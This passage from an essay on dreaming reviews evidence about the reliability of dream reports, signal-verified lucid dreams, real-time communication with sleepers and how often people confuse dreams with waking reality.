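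The evidence from amnesia is weaker than it looks, because people report images at sleep onset within moments, and a patient who cannot form lasting memories may still remember something for that long. The argument from simplicity is stronger. It gives a reason not to believe the cassette theory, though the theory remains possible, as Windt concedes. This will not satisfy a sceptic who, like Descartes, wants proof rather than good odds.

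Windt trusts dream reports only when they are given under ideal conditions, above all with as little delay as possible after the dream, which is why researchers prefer to wake people in the laboratory. The way people are questioned also affects their reports. In one study, people reported ten times as much emotion when they went through their dream reports line by line as when they simply told the dream. Windt also doesn't accept that dreams are always harder to report than waking life. In a two-week study of 16 people, which collected 1,748 reports by day and night, the longest came from REM sleep.

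### Did people once dream in black and white?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a case in which people seem to have been badly wrong about their dreams. Before scientific psychology, writers took it for granted that dreams are in colour. From about 1930 to 1960 the prevailing view was that they mostly have little colour, and in the 1960s the earlier view returned. Black-and-white media may have changed people's dreams, which Schwitzgebel thinks unlikely, or only their opinions about them. He also considers the possibility that dreams, like some scenes in novels, are neither coloured nor black and white, and he recommends admitting that we don't know.

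Windt replies that Schwitzgebel has shown less than he suggests. Opinions about colour in dreams changed in the 1960s, when researchers also moved from questionnaires about dreams in general to reports from people they had just woken from REM sleep. The only study to count colour words in individual dream reports from the 1940s suggests that they were about as common as in later reports. Schwitzgebel uses this to argue that dreams stayed roughly the same while opinions changed, so he is relying on individual reports to show that the general opinions were wrong. Other researchers found that people reported black-and-white dreams much less often when they described the colour immediately on waking, and less often still when they could answer that they had forgotten it.

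Windt's reply works well against the idea that people's reports of particular dreams changed with the media, but less well against the third possibility. Someone who mentions a red coat may have known in the dream that the coat was red without any red in the image, and counting colour words can't distinguish this from seeing red.

### Does the waking mind make up the story?

Rosen rejects the views of Malcolm and Dennett, and in 2013 she called it implausible to deny that people have conscious experiences during sleep. But she challenges the further assumption that people report those experiences accurately. She argues that people often fabricate the story of a dream after waking, because the dream was strange and they remember it poorly. They fill the gaps and smooth out what makes no sense, usually without intending to deceive.

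Her evidence comes partly from ordinary memory. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to recall "The War of the Ghosts", a story full of spirits, and many of them replaced the spirits with more familiar things. Dreams are at least as strange and fade faster. They also leave nothing to check a report against, whereas we can sometimes check a memory of yesterday's lunch against a receipt or ask a friend. But Bartlett's readers recalled the story months later, so his result is weak evidence about reports given ten seconds after waking.

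Two of her examples come from dreams. A man woken from REM sleep said someone had been chasing him but he had felt no fear. In the morning he told the same dream but said he had been afraid, presumably because being chased is frightening. Another sleeper talked during REM sleep about a pretty hat from India made by a camel driver. Woken at once, he could recall only something about an old sheep herder's hat.

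The first example is good evidence that morning reports drift, but only if the earlier report was right, so it supports Windt's preference for immediate reports. The second concerns immediate reports directly, but it mostly shows forgetting, and the researchers weren't certain that one of the mumbled words was "hat". The sleeper also said he didn't remember what it had all been about. His report was incomplete and perhaps partly wrong, but he wasn't passing off a finished story as a memory.

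Rosen also notes that researchers have struggled to match eye movements and sleep-talking to reports of non-lucid dreams, while the match is good in lucid dreams. Fabrication would explain this, since lucid dreamers keep more of their memory and reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the eyes don't follow the scene very closely in ordinary dreams.

The dispute matters to dream scepticism because the sceptic relies on details that people might add to their dream reports after waking. Descartes recalls a dream in which everything was in order and he was convinced that it was real. If Rosen is right, he may have added some of that order and conviction after waking, just as the man who was chased added his fear. A dreamer who never considered whether the scene was real might sincerely say afterwards, "I thought I was awake".

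### Newer doubts and better interviews

Rosen has since moved closer to Malcolm and Dennett. In *Dreaming and Memory* (2024), Gregory and Michaelian summarise the argument of her chapter. Some theories hold that a mental state becomes conscious only if working memory briefly retains it. Memory seems to work badly in dreams, so many dreams may never become conscious. The *Review of Gregory and Michaelian* notes that, on this view, most dream reports are not genuine recollections of conscious experience. The argument depends on those theories of consciousness being right. It also requires evidence that dreamers fail to retain things from one moment to the next, which is different from forgetting where they live.

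Rosen and Ludwig Crespin ask the opposite question in a 2025 paper, *Why Do We Remember Our Dreams So Well?* They use the recollection of dreams to judge whether dreaming is more like hallucinating or imagining. People forget most of their dreams but can sometimes describe the rest at length, so a theory of dream memory has to answer both questions together.

Nemeth (2023), in *The route to recall a dream*, separates three steps that a theory of this kind has to cover: the sleeper has an experience, stores a trace of it, and retrieves that trace on waking. A report can go wrong at each step. If Dennett's cassette theory were right, the first step would not occur.

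According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Demšar and Windt hold in *Studying dream experience through dream reports* (2024) that several smaller problems have replaced the old question of whether reports are evidence of experience. Researchers now ask whether a free account, a questionnaire or an interview suits a given question, and whether the dreamer or an outsider should rate the result. Demšar and Windt note that dream research has mostly recorded what dreams are about and neglected what they are like. They recommend two methods from the study of waking experience. In one, people describe whatever they were experiencing at a chosen moment, and in the other an interviewer helps them go back over a single experience in fine detail.

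Some laboratories already train people to report their experiences. For *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* (2026), volunteers read through the definitions with the experimenters and practised the questionnaire at home every morning for a week. In the laboratory, they first heard a recorded question about what had been going through their minds just before they woke, followed by questions about particular features. This training should reduce misunderstandings of the questions, but it can't restore lost memories, and practice could also teach people what sort of dream the researchers expect.

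### What would change anyone's mind

Rosen wants to check dream reports against other evidence. One of her proposals is to have people imagine a particular event before they fall asleep and see whether it turns up in their dream reports. If it did, the reports could still be accurate, because people may have dreamt of what they had just imagined. Her better proposal is for lucid dreamers to describe the dream as it happens by moving their eyes left and right in a kind of Morse code, which researchers could then compare with the report given on waking. But lucid dreams are unusual, and reports of them are probably more accurate than most.

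She also imagines a film of a dream made from brain activity. Mallett, Konkoly and colleagues are optimistic that such measurements can follow a dream as it happens, so researchers no longer have to rely on reports alone. Windt objects that somebody must first work out which brain activity goes with which dream, and can do so only by asking dreamers. She thinks the ordinary view would lose its support if a better explanation of dream reports came along.

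Both can be right about the film. If a method had agreed with thousands of reports given immediately on waking, it could give good reason to doubt a report it contradicted, particularly one the dreamer had waited until morning to give. It could not show that immediate reports are wrong in general, because those reports would be the evidence that the method is accurate.

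## Can a sleeping person know that they are dreaming, and prove it?

Some people can, some of the time. Sleep researchers have recorded people who realised during a dream that they were dreaming and signalled this to the laboratory before waking.

In the 1970s most sleep researchers doubted that people could know they were dreaming while asleep. Malcolm had argued that nobody can judge anything while sound asleep, and the usual explanation of lucid dreams was that people woke for a few seconds during REM sleep and realised then that they had been dreaming. According to Stephen LaBerge (1990), in *Lucid Dreaming*, nobody had produced evidence of these brief awakenings, but reports given on waking couldn't rule them out either. In 1978 Robert Ogilvie and colleagues recorded two people who woke from REM sleep and described three lucid dreams. The recordings showed REM sleep before each awakening,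 but not whether the sleepers had realised they were dreaming during it. To show that, researchers needed the sleeper to give a sign at the time.

### How a sleeper can signal

The paralysis of REM sleep spares the muscles that move the eyes. The eyes can also follow the dream, so that someone who looks left in a dream may really turn their eyes to the left under closed lids. *Awake or Sleeping?*, a review of states that mix features of waking and sleep, traces the method of eye signalling to these two findings. It works like this:

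1. Before going to bed, the sleeper and the researcher agree on a signal. Usually it is to look as far left as possible, then as far right as possible, and then to do both again. The eyes dart about irregularly in REM sleep, so two full sweeps in a row stand out.
2. Polysomnography runs while the person sleeps.
3. On realising that this is a dream, the sleeper makes the agreed movement in the dream, and the real eyes make it too.
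4. A scorer checks whether the recording around the signal shows REM sleep.
5. After waking, the sleeper describes the dream and says whether they signalled. In the more careful studies, a judge who doesn't know when the report was made tries to find the signal in the recording.

Researchers call a dream that passes these steps a signal-verified lucid dream. The eye movement marks when the person signalled, the other recordings show that they were asleep then, and their report confirms what the movement meant. The movement proves little without the report and a signal agreed on beforehand. A report alone can't show that the person knew they were dreaming while still asleep.

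### Hearne's and LaBerge's sleepers

The psychologist Keith Hearne recorded such a signal at Hull University at 8:07 a.m. on 12 April 1975, as he recounts in *Keith Hearne's Work on Lucid Dreaming* (Hearne, 1991). The sleeper was Alan Worsley, who had had lucid dreams since childhood and who says in *Alan Worsley's Work on Lucid Dreaming* (Worsley, 1982) that he persuaded Hearne to make the recordings. By Hearne's count, 45 nights in one study yielded eight lucid dreams. Hearne also asked people to fake the signals, and they failed.

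LaBerge, of Stanford University, published a larger study in 1981. Five people spent 34 nights in the laboratory and reported 35 lucid dreams, 32 of them after waking from REM sleep. They said they had signalled in 30 of these dreams. A judge who didn't know the times of the reports picked out the right 30-second epoch for 24 of the 30 signals (80%), though LaBerge's chapter gives the figure as 90%.

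In a later paper, also called *Lucid Dreaming*, LaBerge, Levitan and Dement (1986) chose 13 people who said they could have lucid dreams on demand. The participants reported 88 lucid dreams and said they had signalled in 80. The judge matched 76 of these signals to the correct REM period. Six of the 76 dreams were too short to score by the usual rules, and the other 70 were in unmistakable REM sleep when the signal came. The sleepers then stayed in REM sleep for another 115 seconds on average, and in one case for more than eight minutes. Two people supplied 43 of the 76 dreams, so the study is much better evidence that lucid dreaming happens than of what it is usually like.

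One of these recordings contains a correct judgement and a mistaken one from the same dream. The dreamer first signalled "I am dreaming" with two left-right sweeps. They flew about for the next 90 seconds, then thought they had woken up and signalled "I am awake" with four sweeps, although the recording still showed REM sleep. Another 90 seconds later the dreamer realised the mistake and made three sweeps, noticed that this was one too many, and made the correct signal with two. About two minutes after that, the dreamer really woke up and made four sweeps again.

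So the laboratory recorded a false awakening as it happened. The dreamer signalled "I am awake" twice, once while still dreaming and once after waking, and nothing in the signal distinguishes the two. Even a person who had known a minute and a half earlier that they were dreaming could lose that knowledge without noticing.

### Timing what dreamers do

A dreamer who can signal once can also signal at the beginning and end of an action. LaBerge asked lucid dreamers to signal, estimate ten seconds by counting "one thousand and one, one thousand and two", and signal again. The recorded intervals were all close to ten seconds. Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl found in 2004 that dreamers also counted at about their waking speed, but took about 40% longer to do squats than when awake.

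These results count against Maury's idea that a whole dream arises in the instant of waking, and against Dennett's cassette theory, at least for lucid dreams. The dreamers started and stopped their dreamt actions during sleep, in an order they had agreed on beforehand.

In another experiment, two lucid dreamers signalled and then clenched their fists in the dream, and the part of the brain that controls hand movements became active. *The new science of sleep*, a 2024 review, describes this as dispelling any doubt about lucid dreaming, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from two people.

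Eye movements provide a stricter test. People who follow a slowly moving object move their eyes smoothly, but if they only imagine following it, their eyes make small jumps. LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018), in *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, asked lucid dreamers to follow a moving target in the dream and to mark the start and end of the task with eye signals. The dreamers' eyes moved smoothly, as in waking perception. Someone lying awake and picturing the scene would find this hard to do.

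### Asking a sleeper a question

A sleeper might in principle make an eye signal out of habit, since they agreed on it with the researcher in advance. Habit is a much less likely explanation if the sleeper has to answer a question they have never heard before. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021), researchers in four countries put such questions to 36 people.

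The American and Dutch teams spoke simple sums aloud, and the German team sent sums in Morse code, as flashes of light or as tones. The sleepers in all three studies answered with eye movements. The French team studied one young man with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people very sleepy during the day and quick to enter REM sleep. He answered yes-or-no questions, counted taps on his hand and classified spoken words by twitching the muscles used in smiling and frowning, which are also only partly paralysed in REM sleep.

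The teams tried to make contact in 82 sessions. The sleeper reached REM sleep in 57 of them and signalled a lucid dream in 15. The sleeper answered at least one question correctly in seven of those 15 sessions.

| Laboratory | People | Sessions with REM sleep | Sessions with a lucidity signal | Questions asked | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 12 | 6 | 31 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
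| Germany | 10 | 40 | 5 | 54 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 49 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 2 | 65 | 21 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 57 | 15 | 158 | 29 | 5 | 28 | 96 |

The teams took precautions against bias. Three sleep experts scored the recordings without knowing when anyone had asked a question, and a question counted only if at least two of them scored that period as REM sleep. For 26 of the 29 correct answers, all three agreed. Four raters interpreted the responses, three of them without knowing what answer to expect. A response counted as correct only if three of the four interpreted it as the correct answer.

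Most of the 158 questions got no response, and 29 got a correct answer. Guessing probably doesn't explain the sleepers' results on the sums, which each had at least four possible answers. Sleepers got eight right and three wrong, and a person guessing among four numbers would get eight or more right out of eleven only about once in 800 tries. That figure is rough, because it treats the answers as independent and one sleeper answered the same sum twice. The researchers also asked 379 questions in REM sleep when the sleeper neither signalled lucidity nor reported it afterwards. They got one correct answer, one wrong answer, eleven ambiguous responses and no response to the other 366.

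The French participant, who has about four lucid dreams a day, gave 21 of the 29 correct answers, and five other people gave the remaining eight.

### Three sums

One of the five was a 19-year-old American who had only had two lucid dreams before. Earlier that day, the researchers had taught him to associate three rising beeps with asking himself whether he was dreaming. He entered REM sleep after 68 minutes of sleep, and they played the beeps twice. After a very brief arousal he continued in REM sleep and swept his eyes left and right three times, the agreed signal that he was lucid. A voice then said "8 minus 6". Within three seconds he answered 2 by sweeping his eyes left and right twice. The voice repeated the question, and he gave the same answer. He did not answer the next two questions.

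On waking, he described a car park at night that suddenly turned into his favourite video game, in daylight. He remembered thinking it was "probably a dream". He believed he had heard three sums and answered 2 each time, but could recall only the last, "8 minus 6".

To answer correctly, he had to hear the question, remember a code he had learned before falling asleep, do the subtraction and control his eyes. He couldn't have prepared the answer, and the researchers knew when he gave it. The evidence that he knew he was dreaming is his earlier signal and his report, not the sum. But his correct answer makes it much more plausible that the earlier signal was deliberate too.

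In the German laboratory, a 35-year-old experienced lucid dreamer received "4 minus 0" in flashes of coloured light. In his dream, the lights in a doctor's practice began to flicker, and he recognised the flicker as Morse code. He signalled 4. When he woke, he reported that the question had been "4 plus 0".

The laboratory's record shows that his report of the question was wrong. Dream reports can rarely be checked this way. The record can't show where the mistake arose, though. He may have read a minus in the dream and remembered a plus, or he may have misread the code in the dream and reported the dream accurately. His answer fits either explanation, because both sums come to 4.

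Another German participant answered "5 minus 2" correctly without knowing that he was dreaming. He dreamt that he was in bed in the sleep laboratory, where his task was to solve sums given as flashes and beeps. He noticed a lamp beeping, which the lamp in the real laboratory doesn't do, and he worked out the sum and signalled 3. Afterwards he thought that the question had been "6 minus 3", and he said that he hadn't been aware of dreaming.

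His case suggests that the quality of a sleeper's thinking is a poor guide to lucidity. He remembered his instructions, calculated correctly and reported the result in the agreed way while mistaking his dream for the laboratory.

### Reports from inside the dream

Konkoly and some of the same researchers have since had dreamers report changes in their experience as they happened. In *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams* (Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues, 2026), 13 frequent lucid dreamers, four of them with narcolepsy, learned separate signals for closing their eyes in the dream, opening them, seeing something and seeing nothing. Most of the signals were patterns of sniffing, which show up clearly in a breathing recording. Eleven of the dreamers produced 150 signals in REM sleep, and in every case their reports on waking confirmed that they had attempted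 the task.

The researchers couldn't have predicted the answers. People who are awake stop seeing the room when they close their eyes, but in 13 of 25 cases, dreamers who signalled that they had closed their eyes in the dream signalled that they still saw something. One reported that it was "all black" at first, when he signalled that he saw nothing, and that a scene then appeared as he floated out of the laboratory room. Another kept seeing the same view with his eyes shut and began to wonder whether he had really shut them.

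Researchers learn more from these signals than whether the person is dreaming. Because the dreamer sends them during the dream, there is much less time to forget what happened. Researchers still need the dreamer to use the code honestly and correctly, but they can compare the signals with the dreamer's report on waking. Other groups have also used sniffing as a signal. In *Lucid dreaming of a prior virtual-reality experience with ego-transcendent qualities* (2025), lucid dreamers sniffed to mark when they began and finished reliving a virtual-reality experience.

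### Could they only have dreamt that they knew?

Dennett considered lucid dreams when he proposed the cassette theory in 1976. If the brain composes dream stories unconsciously, a story may include its hero realising that he is dreaming, just as a novel might. The sleeper would then have dreamt that he knew he was dreaming, without actually knowing it.

The philosopher Evan Thompson answers this in *Waking, Dreaming, Being* (2014) with the evidence from eye signals. The sleepers remember an agreement they made while awake to signal with their eyes, and they carry it out while still asleep. A memory that first appears on waking could not have caused eye movements ten minutes earlier.

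A defender of Dennett might accept this and still say that the sleeper moved her eyes because she dreamt that she was lucid. But a person who counts to ten in a dream has counted to ten, because counting, unlike climbing a mountain in Malcolm's example, requires nothing outside the mind. Judging seems to be like counting in this respect. If a sleeper notices something impossible, concludes that she is dreaming, remembers what she promised to do in that case and does it, it is hard to name anything that a real judgement would add.

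A suspicion remains that the sleepers made no judgement and did what the experimenters expected. LaBerge replied that sleepers who signalled unconsciously would have left signals without reports of lucidity, that sleepers who invented their signals would have left reports without signals, and that he found neither. His claim to have found no reports without signals is a little too strong, because his judge failed to match six of the 30 reported signals in the first study and four of the 80 in the later one, although sloppy signals would also explain this. The man who solved "5 minus 2" also shows that people can follow instructions in REM sleep without being lucid. Türker and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*, found that people with narcolepsy sometimes responded to spoken words in non-lucid REM sleep.

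The dreamer who falsely signalled waking up is better evidence against the suspicion than either of LaBerge's arguments. This person had one signal for dreaming and another for being awake, switched from one to the other and back as their opinion changed, and even corrected a miscounted signal. Neither habit nor a wish to please explains that sequence well.

### Were they partly awake?

The critics who blamed brief awakenings identified a weakness in the method. Scorers judge sleep 30 seconds at a time, so a sleeper could wake for five seconds, signal and fall asleep again without changing the score. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, a 2024 review, still holds that signalling is "almost always associated with arousal from sleep" and describes lucid dreaming with signals as a way of waking up.

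That is hard to reconcile with Stanford's figures, since people who are waking up don't usually stay in REM sleep for another two minutes. But the critics are sometimes right. Ogilvie and colleagues examined 14 lucidity signals in 1983 and found clear REM sleep before twelve, an ambiguous recording before one and apparent wakefulness before the other. Some recent studies check for arousals within an epoch. In *How sleeping minds decide* (2026), sleepers had to decide whether they were hearing real words, and the researchers excluded every trial that contained an arousal of three seconds or more.

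Another of LaBerge's arguments has held up less well. He pointed out that lucid dreamers who try to feel their bedcovers or hear a bedside clock find only what is in the dream, and concluded that they are asleep to the outside world. But dreamers in the four-country study did hear the outside world. One, dreaming of a party, heard the experimenter's questions as if from a god or the narrator of a film. Either these people were not fully asleep, or sleep doesn't require being cut off from the world. Their recordings favour the second answer, but the researchers raise the possibility that some parts of the brain are in REM sleep while others are awake, a mixture that the standard sleep stages don't cover.

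In 2009, Ursula Voss and colleagues concluded from recordings of three lucid dreamers that lucid dreaming is a hybrid state with features of both REM sleep and waking. Their main evidence was that activity at around 40 cycles per second over the front of the head was high in lucid dreams and in waking but low in ordinary REM sleep.

Much of that activity may have come from the eyes. Just before the eyes jump, their muscles give off a small electrical spike, which electrodes near the forehead pick up and which looks like fast brain activity in the recording. Lucid dreamers move their eyes more than other dreamers, partly because the experimenters ask them to. Benjamin Baird, Giulio Tononi and LaBerge (2022) found that the 40-cycle difference disappeared once they removed these spikes. They concluded that lucid dreaming happens in especially active REM sleep, not in a mixture of sleep and waking.

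In *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming* (2024; final version 2025), Demirel, Gott and colleagues pooled 44 recordings of 26 people from several laboratories, a large sample for this field. They used their own method to remove the spikes caused by eye movements, then compared lucid dreams with ordinary REM sleep and relaxed waking in the same person on the same occasion. At the scalp, waking differed from both kinds of REM sleep, but lucid and non-lucid REM sleep did not differ reliably in the strength of any frequency band.

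Other measures gave less clear results. Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how hard a signal is to compress, tends to be higher in people who are more alert. It averaged 0.113 and 0.114 in two stretches of ordinary REM sleep, 0.117 in lucid dreams and 0.126 in waking, which puts lucid dreams about a quarter to a third of the way towards waking. The researchers also estimated where in the brain the signals came from, and found differences between lucid and ordinary REM sleep. For example, activity in the beta band (12 to 30 cycles per second) was weaker in lucid REM sleep in an area on the right side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Demirel told PsyPost that the study was almost entirely exploratory (*Lucid dreaming sparks complex brain connectivity rarely seen in sleep*). With so many measures and no prediction, some of the differences could be due to chance.

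Researchers still disagree about whether lucid dreaming is a form of REM sleep or a hybrid of REM sleep and waking. Herrero, Corfdir and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory study of non-ordinary states of consciousness during sleep*, count lucid dreams among the states whose recordings differ from both waking and the standard sleep stages. *A narrative review on the neurobiology of lucid dreaming* (2026) still calls lucid dreaming a hybrid. LaBerge takes the opposite position in *Signal-verified lucid dreaming proves that REM sleep can support reflective consciousness* (2010). On present evidence, lucid dreaming looks much more like REM sleep than like waking, with small differences from ordinary REM sleep that researchers have yet to identify precisely.

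For someone who worries about being deceived by dreams, it may not matter much if a lucid dreamer's brain turns out to be somewhat more awake than other dreamers' brains. The dreamer is still lying in bed with slack muscles while apparently flying over a town, and still judges correctly that the town isn't there. One could refuse to call anyone asleep who can make that judgement, but then the claim that sleepers can't know they are dreaming would be true by definition, as it was for Malcolm. The hybrid theory may well help to explain why most dreamers don't notice that they are dreaming, but it doesn't rule out the cases in which somebody did.

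### Few, trained and prompted

The people in these experiments are unusual. LaBerge chose his participants for their talent at lucid dreaming, and the French participant has more lucid dreams in a month than many people have in a lifetime. Surveys suggest that about 23% of people have a lucid dream every month, according to *To be or not to be hallucinating*. Baird's estimate in BrainFacts' *The Fascinating Neuroscience of Lucid Dreaming* is much lower, at about one person in 1,000 who has them regularly without trying. The two estimates probably use different definitions of "regular", and the accuracy of survey answers depends on people remembering and classifying their dreams correctly.

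One good case is enough to show that some people can know they are dreaming and prove it, so an unrepresentative sample does not undermine that claim, though it limits what we can conclude about everyone else. Descartes seems to have held that sleepers keep the use of their intellect and could in principle discover that they are asleep. The experiments support this for the people who signalled, but they do not show whether the many dreamers who never suspect they are dreaming could have done the same.

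One way to find out whether sleepers can know they are dreaming is to teach people to notice it. LaBerge, Levitan and Dement thought that the brain is active enough for lucidity in most REM periods every night and that people usually lack only the intention to notice. Researchers now try to encourage that intention in several ways. Some wake people in the last part of the night, keep them up for a while and have them go back to sleep resolved to recognise the next dream. Others have people practise asking while awake whether they are dreaming, in the hope that they will also ask in their sleep. The beeps in the "8 minus 6" experiment belong to a method called targeted lucidity reactivation, in which people learn to link a sound with this questioning attitude and then hear it softly in REM sleep.

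The method seems to help beginners. In the 2021 study, the American volunteers, who only had to remember a dream a week to take part, signalled lucidity in 6 of 12 sessions with REM sleep. The experienced German lucid dreamers, who did not use the learned sound, signalled it in 5 of 40. The comparison is rough because the German team counted each stretch of sleep in a night as a session, while the other teams counted each nap.

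Other attempts to induce lucid dreams have had modest success. In *Combining Wake-Up-Back-to-Bed with Cognitive Induction Techniques* (2022), seven of 50 people reported a lucid dream after an interrupted night, and five of those seven had made an unmistakable eye signal. In *Inducing Lucid Dreaming Based on a Contemplative Practice of Compassion* (2026), the only participant who became lucid in the laboratory already had frequent lucid dreams. Live Science, in *Just 1 month of virtual reality training* (2026), reported a more encouraging result from a small study, in which people who remembered no lucid dreams from the previous three years learned to dream lucidly after a month of twice-weekly virtual-reality training.

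Konkoly is now trying to find out what makes communication possible. In an experiment that Greenwood (2026) describes in *The New Science of Dreaming*, about 50 people twitch a cheek to show which side a light, sound or vibration comes from, and try to keep doing so as they fall asleep.

Some sleepers who know they are dreaming may not have worked it out from inside the dream. In 21 of the 76 lucid dreams at Stanford, the dreamer had briefly woken up and then slipped back into a dream, and may simply have held on to what they knew a moment earlier. One lay listening to water running in the bathroom while an image of the sea grew brighter, until they could no longer hear the water and there was only the beach. In the sniffing study, when beeps failed, the experimenters sometimes spoke to the sleeper by name and said "You may be dreaming", so a sleeper who agreed had been given the answer.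 The other 55 Stanford dreams are better evidence that a person can work it out from inside, because they began without a noticed awakening, usually when something bizarre made the dreamer stop and think.

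## How often do people confuse dreaming with waking?

Some sleepers know that they are dreaming, but the two-by-two table of states and judgements must also include how often dreamers don't know. Only one row of the table has measured numbers, and the best of these come from the training study by Signorelli and colleagues.

| Actual state | Judged or assumed "I am awake" | "Maybe" | Knew they were dreaming |
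|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Dreaming (873 dreams) | 832 (95.3%) | 29 (3.3%) | 12 (1.4%) |

These figures probably overstate how often people recognise that they are dreaming, because the participants were practising to become lucid and lucid dreams are easier to remember than ordinary ones. Among all the dreams of untrained people, the false-alarm rate is probably above 95%, which is close to the invented 98%.

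The waking row is empty because researchers have little reason to ask people during the day whether they think they are awake. People would very probably say yes, but the hit rate of nearly 100% is still an assumption.

Most of the 832 entries, like the invented ones, will be assumptions rather than judgements. In 1978 the sleep researcher Allan Rechtschaffen described dreams as "single-minded", meaning that dreamers don't step back and reflect on their state. In *Single-Mindedness and Self-Reflectiveness*, Moffitt, Purcell and colleagues objected that he had relied on personal impressions and that lucid dreams showed his claim was too sweeping. They treated single-mindedness and lucidity as two ends of one scale of self-reflection.

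Whether a dreamer who never asks "am I awake?" is mistaken depends on what counts as a belief. *To be or not to be hallucinating* calls ordinary dreaming a normal delusion, because the dreamer holds on to a false belief despite plenty of bizarre evidence against it. Under a stricter definition, only dreamers who considered the question and got it wrong would be mistaken, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

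### Dreaming of waking up

In a false awakening, the dreamer explicitly but wrongly believes they have woken up. Typically they dream of getting up, washing and having breakfast, and discover the mistake only when they really wake. *The experience and impact of living with idiopathic hypersomnia* quotes a person with a disorder of excessive sleepiness who dreamed of getting dressed for work and then woke up late for it. A real sound, such as a ringing phone, often sets off the false awakening, though people sometimes dream the sound too.

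The most useful figures come from a street survey in Moscow. *Awake or Sleeping?* reports that 45% of the 974 people questioned had had at least one false awakening and that 7% had them often. The sample was young, with an average age of 29 according to *Sleep Paralysis and Lucid Dreaming*. The survey counted people, not dreams, so it can't show what share of dreams contain a false awakening. It also missed any false awakenings that people had forgotten. One person can have many. Bertrand Russell wrote that he once dreamt of waking up about a hundred times while recovering from an anaesthetic.

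Recordings of false awakenings are rare. Mainieri and colleagues captured two, and one of LaBerge's sleepers signalled "I am awake" from REM sleep.

*To be or not to be hallucinating* suggests why these dreams are so convincing. Someone who passes almost directly from waking into REM sleep may remain aware of the room, so the dream begins with the same bed, window and door. The author calls this "realistic dreaming". It is a problem for Descartes's coherence test, because a dream of getting up in one's own bedroom connects with the previous evening just as well as a real morning does.

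### Memories of dreams that pass for real events

Other mistakes come after waking. In dream-reality confusion, a person correctly believes they are awake but remembers a dreamt event as something that really happened.

Such confusion is especially common in people with narcolepsy. For *Delusional confusion of dreaming and reality in narcolepsy* (2014), Donjacour, Wamsley and colleagues telephoned 46 patients and 41 healthy people of similar age in Boston and Leiden. All the patients had cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle strength that strong emotion usually triggers. The interviewers asked whether people had ever been unsure if something was real or from a dream. They counted a "yes" only if the person could describe an example in detail, and excluded the brief confusion many people feel on waking.

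By this definition, 83% of the patients had confused dreams with reality, against 15% of the healthy group. Of the patients who gave a further interview, 65% said it happened at least once a week. Only two of the healthy people had experienced it more than once in their lives. Some of the patients' false beliefs lasted for days or weeks.

Several patients acted on what they had dreamt. One man dreamt that a girl had drowned in a nearby lake and asked his wife to turn on the local news, expecting a report. A woman who had dreamt of being unfaithful to her husband felt guilty until she happened to meet the supposed lover and realised they had not seen each other for years. Another patient telephoned about funeral arrangements after dreaming of a death. In earlier case reports, people with narcolepsy accused others of sexual assaults they had only dreamt.

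Narcolepsy results from the loss of brain cells that normally keep sleep and waking apart. More vivid dreaming does not seem to explain the patients' confusion. They had more vivid dreams than the healthy group, but patients who confused dreams with reality did not rate their dreams as more vivid than patients who didn't. Donjacour and colleagues suggest that the disorder may instead cause the sleeping brain to form stronger memories of dreams than usual, though they had no direct evidence for this.

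Confusing dreams with waking can be disabling even for people without narcolepsy. *A non-neurodegenerative REM parasomnia with immersive dreaming and dream-reality confusion* describes a woman in her late thirties who dreamed of ordinary working days four to six times a week. She regularly searched her text messages and emails to check whether a conversation had happened.

Estimates for the general population vary widely. Rassin, Merckelbach and Spaan (2001), in *When dreams become a royal road to confusion*, found that 11.8% of people in one sample and 25.9% in another had been unable to tell dream from reality. *Dream-Reality Monitoring* (Hamatschek, 2019) reviews a 2006 survey in which 73% of first-year psychology students had at least once been unsure whether a memory came from a dream or from reality, and 54% had doubts that lasted. The wording of the question probably explains much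 of the variation, since "ever unsure" includes a moment's doubt about whether one posted a letter or only dreamed it.

These surveys also miss confusions that people haven't noticed, such as a dream that someone still takes for a real event. To catch these, researchers need a record made at the time. Kemp, Burt and Sheen (2003), in *Remembering dreamt and actual experiences*, had people keep a diary of both dreams and real events, and later asked them which entries were which.

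Hamatschek reports that fourteen students recorded 307 dreams. Two to six months later, they judged three of these to be definitely real and were unsure about another three. They sorted more than 98% of all their entries correctly, while outsiders who read the entries sorted about 84% correctly.

People are very good at telling remembered dreams from real events, at least when they have written the dreams down. Writing "I dreamt that..." in a diary may itself help someone remember it as a dream, so the error rate for unrecorded dreams could be higher. Even an error rate of 1% can explain why so many people report having been confused. Somebody who remembers two dreams a week would mistake about one a year for a real event.

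### How people sort their memories

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called the ability to tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones "reality monitoring". As Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986) explain in *Qualities of the Unreal*, the theory holds that perceived events leave memories rich in sensory detail, time and place. Imagined events leave more traces of mental work, such as deciding what to picture next. According to Hamatschek, people first quickly compare a memory with what each kind is usually like, then consider more slowly whether the event is plausible and fits what else they know.

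Dreams interfere with the first step because people don't compose them deliberately. The memory of a dream therefore contains few traces of effort, and in this respect it resembles the memory of a real event. Johnson, Kahan and Raye tested this in 1984 with pairs of people who told each other dreams, some real and some made up. When participants later had to say whether a dream was their own or their partner's, they had more trouble with the real dreams than with the made-up ones.

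This experiment shows that people easily lose track of where a dream memory came from. It is often cited as evidence about confusing dreams with reality, but it did not compare dreams with real events. Participants said they worked out where a memory came from mostly by using other memories connected with the dream, which corresponds to the second, slower step.

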